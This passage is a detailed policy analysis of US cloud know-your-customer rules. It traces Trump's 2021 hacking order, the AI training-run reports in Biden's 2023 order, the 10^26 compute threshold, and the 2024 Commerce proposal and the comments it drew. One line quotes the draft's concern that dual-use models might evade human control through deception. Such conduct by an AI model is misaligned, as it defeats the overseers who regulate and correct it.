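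Egan and Heim began with a gap in export controls. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American providers had no duty to verify who it was. A bill in Congress would have stopped such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought American cloud companies would lose business while China built up its own capacity or found chips elsewhere. They also thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones, because a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time, while nobody can recall a chip once it has reached China.

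They also worried about safety, at home as well as abroad. Future models might help amateurs design biological weapons, automate hacking or behave in harmful, unexpected ways. Customer checks would show officials which companies were building the most powerful models and help them verify the voluntary safety promises of leading American developers.

Under their scheme, the full checks would start at roughly the amount of computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. A provider would identify the customer's company, directors and ultimate owners, check these details against official registers, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because its funding was unclear or it was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations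 that need a license to receive certain American goods.

Egan and Heim said the department could build on the 2021 order. Under their scheme, every cloud customer would go through a light check, and the few above the threshold would face full due diligence. But they were unsure whether the order gave the department enough authority. If the administration decided it did not, they wanted the president to issue a new order explicitly authorizing the scheme. They thought the department would probably need new authority anyway to reach companies that train models on their own machines.

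Biden issued a new order within weeks, and it built on the 2021 order. That does not show that the White House got the idea from Egan and Heim. Their paper is better evidence that AI specialists at the time saw the 2021 order as an unfinished system they could extend.

Customer checks may work better on AI developers than on hackers. A hacker can open a small account with a stolen card and abandon it the same day. Someone who wants thousands of chips for a month will spend tens of millions of dollars. As Egan and Heim pointed out, that customer usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, who already want to know whether the customer can pay. Such a customer could still hide behind a shell company, but could hardly switch to a new one every few days.

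### Reports on foreign training runs

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. The cloud provisions are in section 4.2. Most of the order concerns other matters, from watermarks on AI-generated images to laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

In section 4.2(c), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to report any foreign person who uses their services to train a large AI model with certain capabilities. Each report had to identify the customer and disclose the training run, along with any other information the Secretary requested.

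Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the 2023 order would require providers to report every foreign customer who met the technical test, whether or not the customer had a suspicious profile. It was narrower than their scheme in that providers would not report Americans at all. Biden took the definitions of "foreign person", IaaS product, provider and account from the 2021 order, so the Paris branch of a Boston company would be exempt from these reports, as it was from the identity checks.

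*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which Egan also co-wrote, proposed closing this gap by having cloud providers also record and validate American customers who use computing on the same scale, since dangerous models could come from American developers too. It described Biden's order as the start of a record-keeping role for providers, and suggested that they might eventually verify what customers were doing and refuse service to those who broke the rules.

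Foreign resellers are harder for the United States to regulate directly, so Biden's order regulated them through their American suppliers. An American provider would have to bar foreign resellers from offering its services unless they reported each foreign customer's qualifying training run to the provider, which would pass the reports to the Commerce Department. A reseller would have to tell its supplier, which might also be a competitor, about its largest customers or lose its supply of American computing.

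A provider also has to work out whether a customer is training a model. It can calculate the amount of computing from its bills, because customers pay by the hour for chips of a known speed. A large amount does not prove that the customer is training a model, because running a finished one for millions of users can also take many chips. The provider generally cannot look at the customer's code or data, and some providers sell "confidential computing" designed to make looking impossible. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably tell large-scale training from other work using technical data they already collect, without reading anything confidential. They did not think providers could currently verify finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data.

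### The provisional threshold

Biden left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which technical conditions would make a model reportable, and set a provisional test for the meantime. A model would count if it met both of these conditions:

- its training required more than 10^26 operations, meaning additions, multiplications and other basic calculations
- the training took place on a cluster of machines in a single data center, with connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

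The total work of training is measured in operations, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The 10^20 figure is the speed of the machines in operations per second. The best AI chips of 2023 each performed about 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them.

At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training never reaches this speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 percent utilization, a plausible figure for a large training run, the calculation is:

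- useful speed: 0.4 × 10^20 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second
- time: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A foreign developer would therefore have to rent the whole cluster for about a month before the provisional test required a report. Hardly anyone was doing this in 2023, so the test would have produced few reports at first.

The test was also easy to avoid because a model had to meet both conditions. A developer could rent a cluster half as fast and finish the same training in about 58 days without meeting the second condition. Egan and Heim had recommended counting only total computing and warned that developers might split a project into smaller parts or spread it among several providers. They wanted providers to monitor customers' running totals, with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

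Counting a customer's total computing can also mislead, because developers make trial runs and abandon some attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that the computing a customer rents for a project could be two to four times what the final training run takes. A customer that rents enough computing for 10^26 operations in total may therefore have trained no model close to the threshold.

### How the threshold has aged

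The usual prediction was that a fixed threshold would soon cover too many models. Developers were spending more on computing each year, so many projects would eventually reach a figure that only the largest could reach in 2023. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI computing, forecast that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *AI scaling* page that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a nearly ninefold increase in 22 months. A cluster nine times as fast as the one in the speed condition of Biden's order, at the same 40 percent utilization, would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days.

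By contrast, the limit on total operations would now miss some leading models. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many of the models "used considerably less" and adds that the figures include the later stages of training as well as the first.

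Anthropic is an American company, so Biden's cloud reports would not have covered its models anyway. But its figures show that a developer can now train models this capable while staying below the provisional threshold. A foreign company with equally efficient methods could do the same on rented American chips.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He said a limit of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss some strong models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 for large developers, one-tenth of Biden's figure. McCandlish acknowledged that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

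Egan and Heim had written in 2023 that more efficient training might require a lower threshold and that officials should review the threshold regularly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also recommended updating such thresholds, combining them with other measures, and using them only to pick out models for closer inspection. Biden told the Secretary to revise the conditions as necessary, so lowering the threshold would not have required another executive order.

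The order's 10^26 threshold outlasted the order itself. Kumar and Manning (2025) noted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the AI Diffusion Framework, a later American export rule, also used 10^26 to decide which models to control. The European Union had chosen 10^25 for its AI law.

### The phrase that joined AI to hacking

Because Biden relied on the 2015 emergency over foreign hacking, the reports had to relate to hacking. He met this requirement by limiting them to models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

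Biden explained this only briefly to Congress. In his letter of 30 October 2023, included in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he presented the cloud provisions as a response to the continuing hacking emergency and to "developments in associated technologies", treating powerful AI models as a new form of the hacking threat.

The connection between AI training and hacking is plausible, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws automatically would be useful to a foreign hacking group. The AI order lists this ability among the dangers of advanced models. A warning system would also be much less useful if officials asked who had trained the model only after an attack.

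The 2023 order's wording is much looser than anything in the 2021 order, whose definition of malicious cyber-enabled activities does not cover simply training a model. Biden's phrase concerns what somebody might later do with the model, rather than what the customer is doing with the rented machines. The model only has to have "potential" capabilities that "could" help a hacker, and a great many ordinary programs would meet that description.

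The duty Biden imposed also went further than his legal finding. He found that further steps, including more record-keeping and help for investigators, were necessary to deal with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. That finding would have fitted easily into Trump's order, but Biden then required reports on foreign developers whether or not anyone connected them with hackers.

The provisional test doesn't narrow the phrase, because it measures only computing. Any model above both limits "shall be considered" to have the relevant capabilities, so a foreign weather service that trained an enormous forecasting model would have to appear in a report. The test would miss a smaller model built to break into computers. It could also miss very capable general-purpose models, since Kaplan's figures show that these can stay below the limit.

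Computing power was still a reasonable place to start because a provider can measure it during training. Nobody can test a model's hacking ability until the model exists, and the provider may never have access to it. Officials could have used the reports to decide which developers to ask for more information. The computing threshold was a crude way to find powerful models, and hacking ability was one of several reasons to look for them.

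### Reports from developers under a different law

Section 4.2(a) of the same order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report directly to the government. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over American industry for national defense, so he did not need the hacking emergency.

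| | Section 4.2(a) | Section 4.2(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | IEEPA and the 2015 hacking emergency |
| Who reports | AI developers and owners of large computing clusters | American cloud providers, with information from foreign resellers |
| Subject of the reports | The company's own models or machines | Foreign customers' training runs |
| Minimum contents | Training plans, security measures, control of the finished model, results of safety tests; location and power of clusters | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run |
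| Provisional limit for models | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the stated speed |

Biden did not have to connect the developers' reports with hacking. He gave their purpose as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. This wording also linked two separate subjects, safety testing and the Defense Production Act, but it was broad enough to cover biological weapons and models that evade human control as well as hacking.

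The two laws probably explain why Biden treated Americans and foreigners differently. The emergency statute deals with transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, so it does not easily cover an American developer working in an American data center. A foreign developer may have no American office from which officials could demand test results, but its American cloud provider is subject to US law.

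Both sections use the figure 10^26, although one deals with hacking and the other with a much longer list of dangers. This suggests that the drafters were looking for the most powerful models in general and did not calculate how much computing a model needs to be useful to hackers.

Section 4.2(a) sets a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because even a fairly small one might help someone design a dangerous germ. Section 4.2(c) has no such lower limit, so a foreign company could use American machines to train a biological model well above 10^23 operations without its provider having to report it. This omission suggests that the drafters may have been trying to stay within the hacking emergency rather than simply collect as much information as possible about foreign AI.

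### Stronger reseller checks for the original purpose

Biden also used the AI order to strengthen the 2021 plan against hackers. Section 4.2(d) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to propose rules requiring American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer.

The order's section on resellers does not mention AI training and has no computing threshold, so it would cover someone renting one cheap server for an afternoon. Biden told the Secretary to design the checks around "identifying foreign malicious cyber actors" and to avoid placing an undue burden on resellers. The recordkeeping requirements for resellers and the grounds for exemption are nearly the same as in the 2021 order.

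Trump's order had covered people who sub-lease servers but had not specified what resellers themselves had to do. Section 4.2(d) required the reseller to carry out the identity check and made the American provider responsible for it.

Biden's AI order therefore added a second purpose to the system for catching hackers and, in the same section, made the system more thorough for its first purpose. The two changes supported each other. A reseller that has verified its customers' identities can report who is training a model, and the duty to report training gives American providers another reason to find out what their resellers are doing.

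The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the AI order "builds on" Trump's 2021 order. That is accurate for section 4.2(d). It is less accurate for section 4.2(c), which adds a duty that Trump had not asked for and applies it to people who are not suspected hackers.

### Whether AI revived the stalled rule

Biden's 90-day deadline fell on Sunday, 28 January 2024, and the Department of Commerce published its proposal the next day. The department had missed two earlier deadlines, Trump's in July 2021 and the White House's in September 2023.

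The timing strongly suggests that the AI order determined when the proposal appeared. The department also included in it the reseller checks, which were not due for another three months, and the customer checks from 2021. It could have proposed the AI reports alone and left the rest for later, as the industry executives advising the White House had recommended in September.

The department had a practical reason to combine the new reporting duty with the older identity checks, since a provider cannot report its foreign customers without knowing which customers are foreign and who they are. The department could have limited the checks to customers renting enormous clusters, but Trump had already instructed it to write broader rules, and it had been working on them for more than two years.

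It is less clear that the rule would have failed without AI. Biden's officials had already committed to the 2021 order's identity checks and set a date for proposing them, without giving AI training as a reason. If the department had already sent a draft to the White House for review by October, the AI order may have delayed the proposal while officials added AI training to it. If the draft was still unfinished, Biden's deadline probably forced them to finish it.

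The newer purpose soon came first in descriptions of the rule. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by U.S. Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* (2024), a law firm's note to clients nine days after the proposal was published, introduced it as carrying out Biden's AI order, then added that it also implemented Trump's 2021 order.

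## The 2024 proposed rule and its two duties

On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both presidents' orders, though it named the rule after the emergency over foreign hacking. The rule would require American cloud providers to identify all their foreign customers and report the few who train large AI models. It would add sections 7.300 to 7.310 to the department's regulations on foreign technology in American supply chains. The department expected to give companies a year to comply after publishing a final rule.

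### Which services the rule would cover

The department copied the definition of IaaS from Trump's 2021 order and read it broadly. In the preamble, it wrote that the definition would cover proxy services, the systems that turn web addresses into numerical ones, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. The department excluded companies that only register domain names.

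This reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires that customers be able to run software they choose. Customers can't run programs on a service that looks up addresses. Wiley's lawyers had warned in 2021 that the definition might cover finished software. The department reasons that the term covers any service in which a customer pays for access to someone else's hardware, which makes that warning seem more plausible than it did at the time.

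American resellers could adopt the identification program of the company whose service they resell. As several commenters had asked, a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as a provider. But if the subsidiary has an account with its parent and resells the service, it seems to meet the definition of a foreign reseller and would face much the same checks.

### Identifying customers and their owners

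Section 7.302 would require every provider to have a written customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. The program would have to give the provider a "reasonable belief" that it knows each foreign customer's true identity. The provider would collect nearly everything on Trump's list, from payment details to a log of internet addresses. The department added the places where the customer will use the service and, for a company, every name it operates under, the jurisdiction where it is organized and its beneficial owners. It dropped the national identification number because commenters persuaded it that verifying such numbers was unnecessary and too burdensome.

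A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Providers would have to collect the same details about these people as about the customer, and verify the identities of those who are foreign. Without this requirement, a hacker could register a shell company and give the provider genuine papers for it. The 25 percent test is easy to avoid, since five partners with 20 percent each would all fall below it. The substantial control test might still catch whoever runs the company, but the department did not define the phrase and asked the public what it should mean.

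Providers could verify identities with documents, other methods or both, and the department left the details to them. But they had to decide in advance when they would refuse an account, what a customer could do while a check was pending, and how a legitimate customer who failed the check could seek redress. The draft is unclear about timing. One clause requires verification before the account opens, while another allows a customer to use an account during the check, perhaps with restrictions.

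In 2021, the department had asked whether a duty to verify foreigners would in practice mean verifying everyone. Its 2024 proposal came close to requiring this. According to the preamble, providers would collect basic details from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. But under section 7.302, they would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American. That would seem to require checking the claim against some kind of evidence, as Daniel Castro of ITIF had predicted. Once the provider had determined that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

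Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The department chose this period to give investigators time to request the records if they later suspected an account. Employees could see the records only if they needed to, and providers would have to protect them with encryption or similar methods. These limits would still allow any lawful access, as the limits in Trump's order did.

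### Resellers, certifications and inspections

Section 7.303 would require an American provider to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran an identification program to the same standard. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not doing so, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. The provider would have 30 days to end the relationship after learning that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

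Providers would also file a certification with the department every year under section 7.304. In it, they would describe how they verify customers and detect hacking, state how many customers they have, and list all their foreign resellers. For each foreign customer they had not verified, they would give the date the account opened, their plan for completing the check, and the date they would close the account if the check failed. A new provider would have to file its first certification before serving any foreign customer.

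The department would learn a good deal about providers' methods from the certifications, but not the names of ordinary verified customers, whose records would stay with the provider. Under section 7.305, officials could require any provider to supply a copy of its identification program within ten days, assess the providers they considered risky and request audits.

### An alternative to identity checks

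Under section 7.306, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", approved by its board or a senior manager. The provider would watch for "Red Flags", which the department defined as signs of possible malicious cyber-enabled activity, and respond by, for example, closing an account, accepting only trusted payment methods or notifying the police.

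In deciding whether to grant an exemption, the department would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and whether it had joined an industry group that pools threat data without exposing customers' identities. The Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time. In September 2023, NSTAC had recommended exemptions for good practice and a trial of such data sharing, so the industry got part of what it wanted, but not the delay it had asked for.

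### Reports on AI training

Section 7.308 would require a provider to report whenever it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The department took this term from US export rules, where it includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer such awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that rented out a very large cluster of AI chips for a month and deliberately asked no questions would run a considerable risk that officials would infer knowledge.

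A transaction is covered if it is made by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a qualifying model. The department gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
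- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, but changes made during training give it reason to believe that the model will qualify after all.
- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on machines housed in another company's building. The company doing the training has to report it, and the owner of the building does not.

Under these examples, the duty covers far more than foreigners who rent servers at the list price. The proposed rule also defines training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Read literally, this includes making a small adjustment to a large model that someone else has trained.

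The draft sets no numerical threshold for which models qualify. The department planned to publish the technical conditions later, in what it called interpretive rules, and to update them as the technology changed. Biden's provisional threshold of 10^26 operations would apply until then. Agencies do not normally have to invite public comment before issuing interpretive rules, so the department could have changed the scope of the reporting duty fairly quickly.

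Providers would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. If officials asked for more information, the provider would have another 15 days to supply it.

The department used the freedom Biden had given it to ask for more than the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. A report would also contain:

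- an estimate of the number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- information about training practices, including the chips (the wording here is garbled, but "accelerators" are AI chips)
- the developer's policies for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it
- any security breaches in the past four years that gave outsiders or disloyal staff access to weights or source code

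Section 7.309 sets the same penalties for violating either duty. An unintentional violation would more likely lead to a civil penalty, which a company could contest within 30 days of receiving notice. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and prison. Lying to the department could also violate the general federal law on false statements, which carries a sentence of up to five years.

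### From a new account to a training run

Tejo Language Systems, an invented company in Lisbon, makes translation software and wants to rent a few American servers. Its founder owns 60 percent. A hired chief executive owns 5 percent but makes the main decisions.

Tejo gives the provider its name, Lisbon address, payment details and contact information. It also names the founder and the chief executive as beneficial owners, because the founder owns 60 percent of the company and the chief executive controls it. The provider checks the company against the Portuguese business register and both people against their passports. It then opens the account and starts logging the IP addresses Tejo's staff connect from.

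For two years, Tejo uses its cloud account only to run its website. The provider counts Tejo among its customers in the annual certification but does not name it. An investigator who suspected the account was being used for hacking could ask the provider for the records. Otherwise, nobody in the government would see them.

Tejo then raises money to train a large model of its own. A new investor takes 28 percent of the company, so Tejo must report another beneficial owner to the provider. On 3 June, Tejo signs an agreement to rent a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 2 × 10^20 operations per second and plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Both figures exceed Biden's provisional limits. If the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the training will take about 17 days.

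Tejo plans to start training on 1 July. The provider knows the purpose of the cluster from the negotiations, so it has to report by 18 June. If Tejo had rented the cluster through a Spanish reseller, the reseller would have to report to the American provider by 18 June, and the provider would have to report to the department by 3 July.

Much of the report consists of details that the provider already holds because of the identity check:

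| Detail | Identity check | Training report |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and place of organization | Yes | Yes |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | Yes, including the ultimate owner |
| Places from which Tejo uses the service or requests the training | Yes | Yes |
| Means and source of payment | Yes | Yes |
| Email address and telephone details | Yes | Yes |
| Internet addresses, with dates and times | Yes | Yes |
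| Documents or methods used for verification, and the results | Yes | No |
| Number of operations, dates and chips | No | Yes |
| Protection of model weights and past breaches | No | Yes |

The department even kept Trump's explanation for collecting internet addresses, that they help verify who controls the account. This makes sense for an account that a hacker might take over or pass on. In a report about a training run, the explanation looks like a leftover, and including the addresses would give the government a history of connections by Tejo's staff, although nobody suspects the company of anything.

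### Evidence that AI became a purpose of its own

A provider with an excellent record against hackers could be exempted from the identity checks, but section 7.306 expressly leaves the AI reporting duty in place. This suggests that reporting was meant to do more than catch hackers, since otherwise the same record should count in the provider's favor there too. An exempt provider would no longer have to run an identification program, but it would still have to report Tejo's name, owners and payment details. It would therefore still need to identify its largest AI customers, but because of their AI training.

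The department may have drafted the clause this way simply because it concluded that the presidents' orders gave it no power to exempt anyone from the AI reports. The exemption power in Trump's order covers only rules made under its section on identity checks, and the power in Biden's covers the checks by foreign resellers. Even if that was the reason, the two duties would still work independently.

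Under the section on inspections, officials deciding which providers to assess would consider whether foreign hackers were using a service or were likely to. They would separately consider whether a foreign person was using it to train a qualifying model. After an assessment, they could recommend measures against the risk that someone would use American machines "to train a foreign-owned large AI model" of this kind. Biden had told the department to find out about such training, but here the department treated it as a risk for providers to reduce, even if the developer had nothing to do with hacking.

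A recommendation is weaker than an order, but ignoring one would give officials a reason to assess the provider again. They could also review its transactions under the department's supply-chain rules, which have their own tests and can lead to a ban.

In their annual certifications, providers would have to describe their procedures and tools for detecting AI training runs as well as hackers. Even a small company whose machines could not train a large model would have to do this. But exempt providers would not have to file the certification, so officials might know least about detection at the companies with the best security programs, which could well include the largest ones.

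The department defined Red Flags as signs of hacking, but in the preamble it also used the term for AI training, asking which Red Flags should create a presumption that a foreigner was training a qualifying model.

The definition of a qualifying model goes beyond hacking most clearly in its treatment of disinformation. The model must have capabilities that could aid "aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". Most of the department's examples involve hacking, such as finding software flaws or flooding a website with traffic, but it also listed generating or spreading disinformation and misinformation. The draft's definition of malicious cyber-enabled activities, taken word for word from the 2021 order, covers attacks on computers and data but not false news stories. The department listed "social engineering", which includes tricking employees into revealing their passwords, separately,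 which suggests that it meant something else by disinformation.

The same definition refers to dual-use foundation models, the large general-purpose models for which Biden had required separate reports from developers. According to the draft, such models might, for example, help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The first and third of these dangers need not involve hacking.

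This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the definition also requires a model to be useful for hacking. A model that was good only at designing germs would not meet it. But, as under Biden's provisional test, any model that met the technical conditions would automatically qualify, so the real scope depended on conditions the department had not yet written.

After receiving a report, officials could ask for more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". They could presumably ask Tejo's provider whether the model might help design weapons or whether a foreign army was paying for it. The questions about protecting model weights also make sense if the government considers the finished model dangerous and worries about who might steal it, but they would do little to help identify a hacker who had rented a server.

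The department's broadest statement of purpose is also its least persuasive. To explain why it needed to act, it quoted a passage from the opening of Biden's 2023 AI order about fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and stifled competition. It then wrote that the 2021 order required identity checks "to address these threats". Trump signed the 2021 order 33 months before Biden signed his, so it could not have been a response to that passage, and identity checks at cloud companies would not prevent job losses. The department also got the number of Biden's order wrong here. Its explanation looks hastily drafted, since no clause of the rule deals with these harms.

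### Evidence that hacking still set the limits

The department's only direct way to cut off a foreign customer was still the special measures in section 7.307, which the Secretary could use only if a foreign person or jurisdiction met the hacking tests in Trump's order. Tejo's provider would therefore have to report the run but could let it go ahead.

The department tightened these measures in some respects. A finding would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension, and the Secretary would also have to issue an unclassified explanation and notify two committees of Congress within ten days. Trump's order contained none of these safeguards, and officials who wanted to use the hacking powers against foreign AI companies would have had little reason to add them.

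The purpose clause, section 7.300, begins with foreigners' use of cloud services for malicious cyber-enabled activities and does not name AI training as a concern. It lists three aims: identifying foreign customers and keeping records, preventing hacking, and safeguarding national security. This wording supports the department's position, but only modestly. The first aim includes carrying out both executive orders, which the clause cites by number, and national security is broad enough to cover nearly anything in the rule. The heading above the clause also lists "Large AI Model Training" alongside identity checks and special measures.

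In the preamble, the department tied the AI reports to hacking by arguing that foreign hackers could rent large clusters to train models that would assist or automate their attacks. That reason justifies asking about some training runs, but it explains requiring a report on every foreign developer above the threshold only if officials had no other way to tell which ones were hackers.

The department also made the addition openly. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on the AI definitions as well as the identity checks, and gave the public three months to reply. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University supported the identity checks but wanted the department to hold back the AI provisions until allied countries had agreed to complementary rules. They evidently thought the identity checks could work without the AI reports.

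The authority citation, the list of laws and orders that authorize a set of US regulations, is also odd. The department listed the emergency statutes, a 2019 order on technology supply chains and the 2021 order, but not the 2023 AI order. If the omission was deliberate, the department may have believed the older authorities were sufficient, and the AI reports would look more like an extension of the hacking rules. But the 2021 order does not require anyone to report AI training.

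The omission was more likely a mistake. The department cited Biden's order throughout the preamble and in the purpose clause, and it misnumbered Trump's order in several places. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden had also told Congress that his order was a further step in the hacking emergency, so the department had no obvious reason to hide the connection. After Trump revoked Biden's order, the only cloud order on the department's list was still in force.

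### Estimated costs and unmeasured benefits

The department estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate assumes 25 main providers, some of which already do much of what the rule would require. The high estimate assumes 1,837 companies, adding all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers that the Census Bureau counted in 2020. The department acknowledged that most of these resellers do not resell cloud services, so the high estimate is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

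In the high estimate in the Federal Register (2024), running the identification programs would cost $71.5 million and updating them $72.8 million, together about 84 percent of the total. Processing reports would cost $15.2 million, or about 9 percent. That figure combines the AI reports with paperwork about foreign resellers, so it does not show the cost of the AI duty alone.

The department estimated that an AI report would take 20 minutes on average, the same as an ordinary identity check. This seems too low for a document that covers a customer's owners, chips, security policies and four years of breaches, much of which the provider would have to get from the customer. The tables also have no separate line for tools to detect training runs. If only a few foreigners trained such large models each year, detection might well cost more than reporting.

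The department's estimate of its own costs appears to contain an error. It expected 500 notifications a year, with two officials each spending ten hours on every notification, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the department gave a total of $409,200, which would be correct for four hours each.

The Commerce Department considered exempting small companies but decided against it, reasoning that hackers could use even a small provider to attack an entire network. That is a fair argument for the identity checks, since a hacker needs only one cheap server. But it doesn't apply to the AI reports, because a small reseller is unlikely to have 100,000 advanced chips to rent out.

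The department admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits. It could not say how many attacks had used rented servers, although it called the potential costs of such attacks "undoubtedly high". The benefit also depends on how many attacks the rule would prevent or help solve, which the department did not estimate. Its discussion of benefits covered only hacking and supply chains, and it did not describe any benefit, even an unmeasured one, from learning which foreigners were training large AI models.

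## Objections to the joined rule and its legal position since 2025

*BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman) reports that the Commerce Department received nearly 500 comments on its 2024 proposal. The 2021 advance notice had received 21. Four of the most detailed comments on the proposal came from business groups. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) mainly represents small and medium-sized companies, such as web hosts and domain registries. BSA (2024) is a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Voci (2024) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The fourth comment is a joint letter from eleven associations, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). The Chamber and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition also signed that letter, so the four comments are not fully independent.

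The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) is a civil liberties group. Two comments came from people who work on AI policy: the Georgetown researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024).

### Who wanted to separate the two purposes

| Commenter | Identity checks | Reports on AI training | Joining the two |
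|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Narrow them and make exemptions easier | Keep for runs above 10^26 operations, with customers reporting themselves | Wanted separate rules |
| Voci | Drop them or narrow them a great deal | Narrow to very large runs and countries of concern | Wanted separate rules |
| CCIA and ten other associations | Rely on abuse-deterrence programs instead | Rework, and consider limiting to countries of concern | Wanted separate rules |
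| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Withdraw | Delay until the public can comment on the technical conditions | Opposed the whole rule |
| CDT | Accept, but with less data kept for less time | Drop, or limit to providers outside a 1986 privacy law | No objection to joining them |
| Feldgoise and Dohmen | Go ahead | Wait until allies adopt similar rules | Wanted identity checks first |
| Center for AI Policy | Keep, with stronger enforcement | Keep, and add reports related to weapons of mass destruction | No objection to joining them |

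BSA gave the clearest reason for separate rules. Trump's 2021 order and Biden's AI order both require companies to know their customers, but BSA argued that the first deals with the misuse of American cloud services, while the second deals with "managing the legitimate use of US IaaS products to train AI models". BSA still thought that customer checks could help officials see who was building the most capable models.

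The Chamber and the associations mainly wanted more time to discuss the AI reports, but they disliked the hacking rule's identity checks at least as much. Voci asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order itself. Microsoft also wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

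Feldgoise and Dohmen thought identity checks would help find both hackers and people who might train models for hacking, but they objected to the timing of the AI reports. They worried that allied governments might resent American officials learning about their companies' models, and that developers might move to foreign clouds to avoid the reports. There was some evidence for the first worry. Allison and Triolo (2024) report in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that French AI experts had told President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

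In the meantime, Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested, the department could build a website to receive providers' annual certifications and later adapt it to collect AI reports. Separate rules might not have kept the two purposes apart, then, because a system first built to counter hacking would have made the AI reports easier to add.

CDT worried about how much personal data providers would collect and when the government would see it, but did not object to AI as a new subject. Many providers would keep copies of Americans' passports, including those of journalists and dissidents, to prove that they had checked customers properly. CDT wanted providers to destroy these copies promptly, and to keep less information about foreigners, for less than the proposed two years.

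BSA suggested a 90-day limit on keeping records, which would make them much less useful against patient hackers. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for months, so under that limit, records of a server they gave up early in the campaign could have been deleted before anyone started looking.

### Unclear scope and standards

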